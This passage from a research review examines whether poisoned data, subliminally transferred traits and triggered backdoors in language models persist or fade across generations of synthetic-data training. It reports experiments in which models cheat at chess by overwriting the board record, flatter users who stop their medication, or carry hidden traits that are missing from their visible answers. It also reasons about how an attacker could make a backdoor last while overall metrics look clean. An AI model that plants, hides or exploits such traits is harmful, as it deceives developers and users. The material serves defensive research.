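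Harmful traits can also pass through data that shows no sign of them. In *Beyond Owls*, researchers steered a teacher model to cheat against a chess program, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

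The attacker can't be sure exactly what the student will learn. In Zhao and Zhong's tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75.3 per cent of cases. For instance, a teacher with a preference for emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. That could ruin an attack that depended on an exact product name, but could matter much less for one meant to make a model generally hostile.

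The attack also takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, compared with the 25 or 50 poisoned examples that Chaudhari and colleagues used for visible advertisements. In the number experiments, the students trained only on the biased teacher's output. Real datasets mix many sources, which might weaken the effect.

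A trait that does get through can be hard to find. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about animals under that prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent without one, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent, so the prompt had become something like an accidental trigger. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

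Whether a dataset is safe also depends on how the student is trained. The 25,800 sequences that barely affected a fully fine-tuned student had a strong effect on one trained at rank 1, so a developer who tested them with one training method could wrongly clear them for another.

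## What does model collapse predict for rare poisoned content?

Poison usually makes up a small share of the data a teacher model generates, and rare content disappears first when models train repeatedly on model output. This suggests that most poison should die out after some generations without anyone removing it. The theory of model collapse supports this for some kinds of poison, but it also predicts that the standard remedies for collapse will preserve poison, and that a backdoor can get stronger on prompts containing its trigger.

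### Why rare content disappears first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly.

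Researchers divide model collapse into two stages. Early on, models lose the tails of the original data, meaning its least common content. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Three kinds of error add up over the generations. Statistical approximation error comes from training on a limited number of examples, which may leave out rare ones by chance. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can miss the best solution even with unlimited data.

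Shumailov and colleagues consider the first kind of error the most important, and it affects rare content most. If something has a probability below one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 examples will contain it less than once on average. The other two kinds of error can add content as well as remove it. Later models in the Wikipedia experiment wrote some text that the original model would never have produced.

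### How avoidable is collapse?

Studies agree that replacement leads to collapse when the datasets stay the same size, but they differ on how much human data a developer needs to prevent it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. Test error rose over the generations when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when synthetic data was added to it. Using larger synthetic datasets without the old data only slowed the decline. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the image generators seemed to stop producing rare details such as glasses and accessories even when the old data was kept, although they still varied major features such as gender.

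Accumulation makes the dataset larger with each generation. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied a method that uses less data, combining the original human data with only the newest synthetic data. They proved that training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of human data is large enough. When the data was half human and half synthetic, a face generator did about as well as one retrained only on real photographs.

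Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion: even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. Their main results concern linear regression, a simple method for predicting one quantity from others. When data are plentiful, the extra error in their model is roughly

$$s^2 D,$$

where $s$ is the synthetic share and $D$ measures the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data can't remove this error, but at a share of 1 per cent it is only one ten-thousandth of $D$.

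These results are compatible, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" for error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops shrinking. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, also note that definitions vary. They show that even when each dataset replaces the last, error can be kept from growing if the datasets expand fast enough. When a model estimates an average and each dataset is twice as large as the last, the expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the first model.

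Other recent theory is mostly reassuring about the long run. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the human share shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a bell-curve model in which every batch mixes new human and synthetic data without labels. The model eventually reaches the right answer with any fixed share of new human data, but progress slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

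Developers who can tell human data from synthetic data can do better by weighting them differently. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) calculate in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that with equal amounts of new human and synthetic data, the human data should get about 62 per cent of the weight.

In practice, the speed of collapse matters more than its eventual outcome. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, argue that variance in theoretical models usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, while the diversity of generated images falls quickly. In their tests under replacement, generators made new images at first but ended up copying their training images.

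Nearly all of these remedies keep models close to the data they started with, or to new data from the same source. If that data already contained the poison, the remedies preserve it too.

### Resampling a rare behaviour

A simple model shows how fast chance alone would remove poison. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of $n$ training examples. The model reproduces that share exactly and writes $n$ new examples, which replace the old ones. The expected share is still $p$, so the growth factor is 1, but the actual number varies. The probability that the new data don't contain the behaviour at all is

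$$(1-p)^n.$$

If one example in 1,000 shows the behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 examples used to train the next model has a 37 per cent chance of containing none that show it. If the behaviour is lost this way, later models cannot relearn it from the data.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed this process in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. If it continues long enough, the behaviour either dies out or, with probability $p$, takes over the whole dataset. The table uses their formula to estimate the chance that the behaviour is still present.

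| Poisoned examples at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

Takeover by chance is too slow to be a practical worry. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that the process matches the Wright–Fisher model in genetics, which describes how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a population of fixed size. In that model, if a single copy takes over, it takes about $2n$ generations on average, or 2,000 in this example.

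Random sampling also removes poisoned examples slowly unless there are only a few, so it can't explain why ordinary poison faded so quickly in Liang and colleagues' experiments. If 2 per cent of examples are poisoned, resampling 5,000 answers would almost always give between 70 and 130 payloads. The teacher with the false value of e wrote about 11 because its prompts seldom called for the payload, which is a separate cause of loss from model collapse.

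Chance matters less under accumulation, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. If every generation adds $n$ examples, the variance of the final share is at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots\right)\approx 0.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For 100 poisoned examples among 5,000, the typical deviation is 0.16 percentage points, so the share would settle close to 2 per cent. For one poisoned example among 1,000, it is 0.08 points, nearly as large as the 0.1 per cent share itself. Turgeman and Tirer prove a similar limit for their bell-curve model, where the expected squared error in the average is never more than twice that of the first model.

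### The effect of temperature

So far the model has sampled each behaviour at its learned rate. Developers can change this with the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, write its effect as

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower one favours options that were already likely.

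When a model chooses between two options at a temperature of 0.8, a behaviour with a probability of 10 per cent falls to 6.0 per cent in the first round of synthetic data and 3.1 per cent in the second, while one that starts at 90 per cent rises to 94.0 and then 96.9 per cent. These changes are much faster than those caused by chance, and they don't depend on the size of the dataset. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When each round of synthetic data replaced the previous data, error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

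A backdoor could grow stronger on prompts that contain its trigger while the same behaviour becomes rarer on other prompts. Suppose a backdoored model refuses 90 per cent of prompts that contain the trigger and 10 per cent of those that don't. After two generations at a temperature of 0.8, it would refuse 96.9 per cent of triggered prompts and 3.1 per cent of the rest. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the overall refusal rate would fall from 10.1 to 3.2 per cent. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would conclude that the problem was going away.

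This is an inference from the model, not an experimental result. It assumes that one token determines whether a response is a refusal, that each student learns both rates exactly, and that the prompt set contains the trigger. If the prompts lack the trigger, the synthetic data contain no triggered refusals to reinforce the backdoor. A student that restarts from a clean model would then probably lose the backdoor, while one that continues from its predecessor's weights might keep it.

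How often a behaviour occurs overall is therefore a poor guide to how temperature will affect it. This may be why Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher advertised about as often when it always chose the most likely token as when it sampled. If it was nearly certain to advertise in some summaries and nearly certain not to in others, lowering the temperature would have changed little.

A low temperature can also make a rare payload more common at the open insertion points that the Virus Infection Attack targets, if every alternative is even rarer. Suppose the payload has a probability of 2 per cent and 98 other continuations have 1 per cent each. At a temperature of 0.8, the payload's share rises to 2.4 per cent after one generation, 7.8 per cent after five and about 87 per cent after ten.

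Other sampling settings can remove rare options immediately. Xie and Hu warn that tight limits on which tokens a model may choose cut rare content out of the next training set. A payload would disappear if its first token fell below the limit. High temperatures make rare options more likely. At a temperature of 1.25, the behaviour's probability would rise from 10 per cent to 14.7 per cent, so a developer who raised the temperature to get more varied data could also get more poison.

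### The pull of the base model

Cognitive scientists study similar chains, which they call iterated learning. One person learns a language or rule from examples, then produces new examples for the next person to learn from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed idealised learners who start with a prior, a view of how plausible each hypothesis is before they see any data. Each learner updates this prior on the examples, then picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the updated probabilities.

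Such chains drift towards the prior, whatever the first learner believed. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $d$ be the examples that one learner passes to the next. If the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior, another round leaves them unchanged:

$$\sum_h \pi(h)\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h'\mid d)=\sum_d P(d)\,P(h'\mid d)=\pi(h').$$

Under mild conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else also ends up with this distribution. The examples determine how long that takes. Griffiths and Kalish also found that chains of learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate the prior, which resembles the effect of a low temperature.

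For language models that restart every generation, the nearest thing to a prior is what the base model tends to do before fine-tuning. Suppose this tendency carries as much weight as 100 imaginary examples, the dataset has 1,000 real ones, and the base model shows the behaviour at a rate $r$. The share then changes from $p$ to

$$\frac{100r + 1000p}{1100}.$$

After ten generations, a poisoned share of 2 per cent falls to 0.8 per cent if the base model never shows the behaviour, but rises to 19 per cent if the base model shows it 30 per cent of the time. In the second case, the poisoned data had in effect been keeping the behaviour below the base model's own rate.

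The comparison predicts that behaviour the base model rarely produces on its own, such as giving a false value of e or responding to a meaningless trigger, will fade. Behaviour it already tends towards, perhaps flattery or a preference for a famous brand, should settle near the base model's usual rate. An attacker who wanted lasting influence would do better to strengthen a tendency the model already has, although after many generations the result would be hard to distinguish from the base model's ordinary behaviour.

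Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, and no one can measure their priors directly. In continual training, the poison can also become part of the next model's starting point, which should weaken the original base model's influence. Experiments that follow planted traits through many generations are a more direct test.

### When poison has an advantage or a fresh supply

In the resampling model, poison is neutral, with a growth factor of 1, but measured factors can be far from 1. The factor was 0.11 for the ordinary false value of e and 43 for the most successful Virus Infection Attack. If the factor stays at 0.11, 100 poisoned examples fall to about 11 in one generation and about one in the next, and the last can easily disappear by chance. Geneticists call this kind of advantage or disadvantage selection and add it to the Wright–Fisher model. Using reward models or checkers to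 choose which outputs enter the next dataset can have a similar effect.

Poison that tends to spread can still die out by chance. If each poisoned example leads to a random number of new ones, averaging 1.5, a single example has a 42 per cent chance of eventually leaving no descendants. The chance that ten independent examples all die out is about 1 in 6,000.

Student models also generalise instead of simply reproducing the shares in their training data. They can pick up a trait from examples that show no sign of it, or learn a planted behaviour without its exact trigger. The measured share also depends on what researchers count. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on real pictures of clothing mixed with generated ones, some of which they had distorted. After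 six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Similarly, a count of loosely related answers could stay steady while the attacker's exact payload disappeared, or could miss a payload that had survived in different words.

Human data can dilute poison only if they are clean. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), a related analysis of image generators, shows that when a share $\alpha$ of each dataset is fresh real data, errors from $m$ generations ago are multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. If half of the data are fresh, an error from three generations ago counts for 1/64 as much. This measure is based on squared differences, so the corresponding poisoned share in the resampling model would fall to 1/8 of its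 original value.

If the fresh data contain poison at a rate $r$, they renew it every time. With a constant growth factor $g$ for the synthetic part, the poisoned share follows

$$p_{t+1}=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)g\,p_t.$$

For neutral poison, where $g=1$, the share always ends up at $r$, and more fresh data gets it there sooner. If half of the data is fresh, $r$ is 2 per cent and $g$ is 1.5, the share settles at 4 per cent, twice the rate in the human data.

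Sampling at a low temperature doesn't necessarily remove poison either if new human data keeps reintroducing it. In Marchi and colleagues' model, low-temperature sampling reduces the behaviour's share and human data raises it, until the two effects balance. If half of each dataset is human text with the behaviour at 10 per cent, and the rest is synthetic text sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the share settles at about 6.8 per cent.

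When the fresh data are clean, the poison shrinks only if $(1-\alpha)g$ is less than 1. If the growth factor $g$ is 1.5, more than a third of each dataset would have to be clean human data. If $g$ is 43, the human share would have to be almost 98 per cent, at least until the poison became so common that its growth slowed. Clean data may also do little against a backdoor, because ordinary human text rarely contains the trigger and so gives the student few examples of the correct response to it.

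## Do planted traits grow or fade over many generations?

Most planted traits fade or hold steady when each generation trains on the output of the one before. They grew reliably only when each round started from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Biases that a model already had are a partial exception, since they increased in several experiments.

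### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test, using Qwen and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. They used a small set of examples to plant one of seven traits in a first model, called the seed model, then trained each later model on text that its predecessor had written. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment learned from reckless financial advice.

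Another language model scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score after cycle $j$, a run counted as growth when

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\bigl[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\bigr]\ge 15.$$

One high score in the fourth cycle or later is therefore enough, even if the score then falls. A seed model that already scores above 85 cannot qualify.

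The main supervised fine-tuning runs trained models on questions and answers, restarting from the original model each cycle. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on tiny differences in the data. The faith in luck grew when it was planted with 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40, but when it was planted with 26, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the outcome more stable. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, and in longer runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

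The second method trained models on free-form documents to imitate pretraining on a small scale. Each model continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and the next model trained on those continuations. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or declined with 50.

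### Repeating the runs that grew

Roe and colleagues then took supervised runs in which a trait had grown and repeated them with the same settings but different random numbers. In half of the repeats they kept the original seed model, and in the other half they trained a new one. The table shows in how many repeats the trait grew again.

| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
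| Hopelessness, continual training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Faith in luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column makes growth look more fragile than it is, because the number of seed examples was often close to the minimum needed to plant the trait at all. For hopelessness, 14 examples gave a score of about 5, 16 gave about 40, and 18 gave more than 80. Many of the new seed models never acquired the trait, so later cycles had nothing to strengthen.

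The middle column is a fairer test of growth, and its results depended heavily on the trait, with hopelessness accounting for 36 of the 43 successes. These rates also come only from settings that had already produced growth once, so they are weak evidence of how often growth would occur in a randomly chosen setting.

### Why preference training is different

The third method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates a developer whose users consistently prefer the latest version.

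For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model at the start of the round, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability, relative to that starting point, compared with the rejected one. If the round starts from the previous model, the gain comes on top of all earlier gains.

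Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model shows a trait in 5 per cent of its answers and each round of training doubles the odds. Under continual training, six rounds turn odds of 1 to 19 into 64 to 19, or 77 per cent. If every round restarts from the original model, the odds never exceed 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent.

In the experiments with continual training, the planted faith in luck grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per cycle, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle instead restarted from the original model, traits mostly stayed level. They grew in only one restarted setting, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and scores there stopped rising after the second cycle.

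Under continual DPO, bliss rose a lot, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment barely changed. These results give little reason to think an attacker could plant misalignment and rely on preference training to amplify it, although stronger settings might change that.

Carrying over the weights is not enough by itself to make a trait grow. Continual training on documents produced no growth, and hopelessness behaved much the same in supervised fine-tuning whether or not each cycle restarted. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. Roe and colleagues got growth even when they took those answers from the model two cycles back instead of from the original, so a small difference between recent versions was enough to keep the trait moving in one direction.

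### Growth often ruins the writing

When traits grew in supervised fine-tuning or document training, the models' writing usually got worse. One model scored nearly the maximum for faith in luck with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. Hopeless models apologized over and over. Some of the measured growth in hopelessness may therefore be deteriorating writing that happens to sound hopeless, which could also explain why this result was the easiest to reproduce.

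Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural protection, since a developer would notice a model that had stopped making sense. But under continual DPO, coherence scores often stayed high even as traits grew and sentences became very short. In some supervised runs, sycophantic models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. A developer who checked only the quality of the writing could miss the problem in both cases.

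### Ten generations of a hidden preference

Roe and colleagues trained their models on text that openly showed the trait. Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait can last when the text shows no sign of it, a question about subliminal learning that Xie and Hu had recommended studying.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 90 examples that all named owls, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on these answers, had it generate the numbers for training the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations. They ran three such chains and asked each model 20 questions that called for choosing an animal.

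| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Internal probe, relative to the teacher | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so a rate of 21.1 per cent after ten generations is a clear trace of the first teacher. The rate fell by nearly half in the first step, the only one in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation mentioned owls about 90 per cent as often as the one before, on average.

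The probe measures how far a model's internal activations have moved in the direction that the owl training moved the teachers. Let $h(M,q)$ be the activations of model $M$ at the end of question $q$, and let $v$ be the average direction of the teachers' shift, scaled to length 1. The score is

$$v\cdot\bigl[h(M,q)-h(\text{original},q)\bigr].$$

For each chain, $v$ came only from the teachers of the other two chains. At the layer used for the table, the teachers had moved by roughly 160 units, so a student with a score of 92 would have kept about 57.5 per cent of that shift.

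The probe score fell more and more slowly. At generation $k$ it was nearly proportional to $k^{-0.11}$, so each doubling of the number of generations reduced it by about 7 per cent. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the scores of the next three to within 0.002. If the trend continued, the score would still be 45 per cent of the teacher's after 100 generations. Vo and colleagues don't claim that the trend would continue, and ten generations are too few to show whether the score would eventually fall to zero or level off above it.

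### Present inside, absent in the answers

All the models were trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75 to 87 per cent of their answers, so the questions could bring out the preference. Yet the students' probe scores remained positive on every question, at 26 to 29 per cent of the teachers' scores.

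A positive score doesn't prove that the remaining shift is about owls. In another chain, where the trait failed to pass on, students tested with the default prompt still had positive scores, 15 to 18 per cent of their teacher's. A decoy direction built only from questions about dolphins also gave scores about as large as those from a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins.

The steering test is better evidence. Vo and colleagues measured the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the original model's under the default prompt, then added that difference to the original model's activations as it generated answers. The steered model mentioned owls in 21.1 per cent of answers with the default prompt and 18.9 per cent with the empty one. When they repeated the procedure with students from two control chains, the model never mentioned owls.

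The students had therefore kept a change that could produce the preference, even though they didn't express it under the empty prompt. The added vector was 93 per cent of the size of the layer's normal activations, so the test shows what the change can do when amplified. Its effect in the students themselves may be smaller.

So a developer can't conclude from a clean result under one system prompt that a model has lost a trait. Vo and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether a model that never expresses the trait can still pass it on.

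### How much data the filter let through

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the filter kept between 1.5 and 96.5 per cent of their number data. The teacher with the lowest pass rate mostly wrote text instead of numbers. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed, and its student showed almost no preference for owls.

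The small amount of data alone could explain this failure. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, the students mentioned owls in 3.9 per cent of answers, compared with 36.7 per cent for a student trained on the full dataset and 2.5 per cent for the original model.

Two teachers with larger fine-tuning adapters mentioned owls in 83 and 72 per cent of their number answers, and the filter removed most of their data too. A teacher that mentions its trait very often may therefore pass on less of it through a strict filter. That protection would weaken if the developer kept generating answers until enough clean ones had passed the filter.

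The differences between teachers also limit how widely the main result applies. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers had high pass rates, so the 21.1 per cent figure comes from chains in which transfer had a good chance from the start. A randomly chosen teacher might do worse.

### Biases the model already had

Political and social biases behave differently from planted traits in some experiments. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model then rewrote the whole set by continuing the original articles in short blocks, and the next model trained on the result.

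A classifier judged 46.8 per cent of the articles GPT-2 wrote before any fine-tuning to be right-leaning and 47.9 per cent centrist, leaving about 5 per cent left-leaning. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7 per cent after GPT-2 was trained on the balanced human articles. It peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation of synthetic training and then levelled off.

Keeping a random 10 per cent of the human articles in every round brought the share down to 41.9 per cent by the tenth generation, and accumulating all the data brought it to 42.7 per cent. But keeping human data did not help when Wang and colleagues began with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent, presumably because the retained articles were centrist too.

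GPT-2 generated the articles deterministically, which has much the same effect as a very low temperature and probably contributed to the increase. Its text had also become largely incoherent by the tenth generation, so the classifier was classifying the political leaning of repetitive fragments.

Wang and colleagues argue that growing bias and model collapse have different causes. Among 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose weights changed with the bias and 1,033 whose weights changed with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, but unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap is weak evidence of a common cause. In the conference version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used simulations to show that bias can grow without sampling error, the main cause of collapse.

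In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model trained on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions, then went through five rounds of training on synthetic biographies. In one version of the experiment, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three human examples.

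To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between two professions for a person described in a biography. For each profession $c$, they compared its accuracy for men, $a_{c,m}$, with its accuracy for women, $a_{c,w}$, and combined the differences into one gap:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(a_{c,m}-a_{c,w}\right)^2}.$$

The table gives this gap in percentage points. It was 13.2 in every case after the initial training on human biographies.

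| Later training data | Weights | After one more round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same human biographies | Continual | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Completed by the model | Continual | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Completed by the model | Restart | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Written after three examples | Continual | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Written after three examples | Restart | 16.4 | 18.9 |

Synthetic data clearly widened the gap, since repeated training on the human text did not. But much of the increase came in the first round. With completed biographies and restarts, the gap was almost the same after five rounds as after one, which looks more like a single jump than compounding growth.

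Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continual training makes the problem worse, but it did so only for completed biographies. In the continual run with newly written biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank. By the end, the model scored 24.6 per cent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing, so the gap probably shrank because the model had deteriorated.

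Results for single professions also varied a lot from round to round, so small differences between rounds mean little. In one restarted run, the model was 49.4 points more accurate for female nurses than for male nurses after the fourth round, but only 11.7 points more accurate after the fifth.

Both studies found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor warning sign. In Proskurina and colleagues' continual run with completed biographies, perplexity on the training data improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap widened. In Wang and colleagues' study, perplexity also improved while the articles deteriorated, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

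A third study suggests that bias moves towards a level typical of the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) used a Gemma model to write new instructions from old ones for three rounds. They started with 50 instructions at each of three levels of gender bias and ended with 6,250. The share of instructions whose meaning leaned strongly towards one gender rose from 8.0 to 10.9 per cent in the least biased set. It fell from 18.0 to 13.4 per cent in the middle set and from 27.3 to 20.3 per cent in the most biased set.

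Kattamuri and colleagues put the common level at 11 to 13 per cent, but the most biased set was still far above that after three rounds. A different measure, based on counting stereotyped word pairs, rose from 20.0 to 34.2 per cent in the least biased set and hardly changed in the most biased one. The Gemma model was never trained on this text, so the experiment shows how repeated prompting pulls data towards one model's usual output, without the added effects of training.

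### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement over whether planted traits grow or fade comes from the original model's existing tendencies. GPT-2 leaned right before fine-tuning, so synthetic training reinforced that tendency. Qwen almost never mentions owls unprompted, and its planted preference for them faded. Both results fit the idea that a chain of models drifts towards the habits of its base model. Hopelessness does not fit, because it grew the most reliably of all the traits even though the original models scored below 5 for it.

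Whether a trait grows or fades also depends on the amount of data, but there is no single threshold. With 30 or 40 examples per cycle, a few unusual answers can strengthen or weaken the trait in the next model, much like chance in the resampling model. A few hundred answers that openly expressed bliss were enough to preserve it, but 444 lists of numbers were too few to preserve a preference for owls. Each list presumably carries a much weaker signal than an openly blissful answer, so a hidden trait needs more data to survive.

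Whether each model starts from its predecessor's weights only sometimes determines if a planted trait grows or fades. It decided the outcome in preference training, but not when models imitated their predecessors' documents, and in the gender-bias experiments it had opposite effects with the two kinds of synthetic biography. Selection may matter more. DPO favours the newest model's answers over older ones in every round, and deterministic generation favours the most likely continuation. Imitating randomly sampled text doesn't consistently favour particular outputs in this way, and traits mostly held steady or faded when models were trained like that.

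### Triggered backdoors

A literature search found no experiment that follows a triggered backdoor through three or more generations. The closest studies cover fewer generations or track a single model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and measured it after each later stage of the same model's training. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers to prompts without the trigger.

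*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) covers one round of synthetic data. The attack hides triggers in test questions that a developer might rewrite into new training examples. Triggers differed widely in how well they survived the rewriting. Two of them, an unusual style of brackets around the answer options and the topic of AI, still had success rates above 99 per cent in a model trained on the rewritten questions.

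Vo and colleagues' owl chains offer a hint about longer sequences. By the tenth generation, the default system prompt worked like an accidental trigger, as it did in Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment. But that prompt was in every training example of every generation, while an attacker's trigger might appear in one prompt in a thousand, or in none. We can't tell from the owl chains whether a backdoor would last under those conditions.

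## Do reward models and automatic checkers stop poison or multiply it?

Reward models and automatic checkers can do either, depending on how the poison affects an answer's score. Developers can use them, or people, for curation, which means choosing which model outputs enter the next training set. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Curation removes poison that lowers an answer's score and multiplies poison that raises it. Poison that doesn't affect the score passes through at its existing rate.

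### Selection by reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when curation continues for many generations. They had in mind image services that offer several pictures for each prompt and keep the one the user picks. In their model, a curator sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

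$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward, a number for how much the curator likes an output. The next model trains only on the outputs picked. When there are many candidates, the probability of each output changes in every round to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds of one output against another by $e$ to the power of the reward gap. With a gap of 1, which is a moderate preference, a curator choosing between two outputs would pick the favoured one 73 per cent of the time, and the odds would grow by a factor of 2.72 per round. A behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of outputs would then reach 29 per cent after six rounds and 52 per cent after seven. With a gap of −1, a behaviour that starts in 2 per cent of outputs would fall to 0.75 per cent after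 one round and 0.014 per cent after five. If the gap is zero, the odds stay the same.

Fewer candidates slow this down, because a curator can't pick a rare behaviour that isn't among them. Ferbach and colleagues show that an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of $K$, the number of candidates, in one round. With four candidates and a reward gap of 1, a rare behaviour grows by a factor of 1.9 per round and takes eleven rounds to pass 50 per cent.

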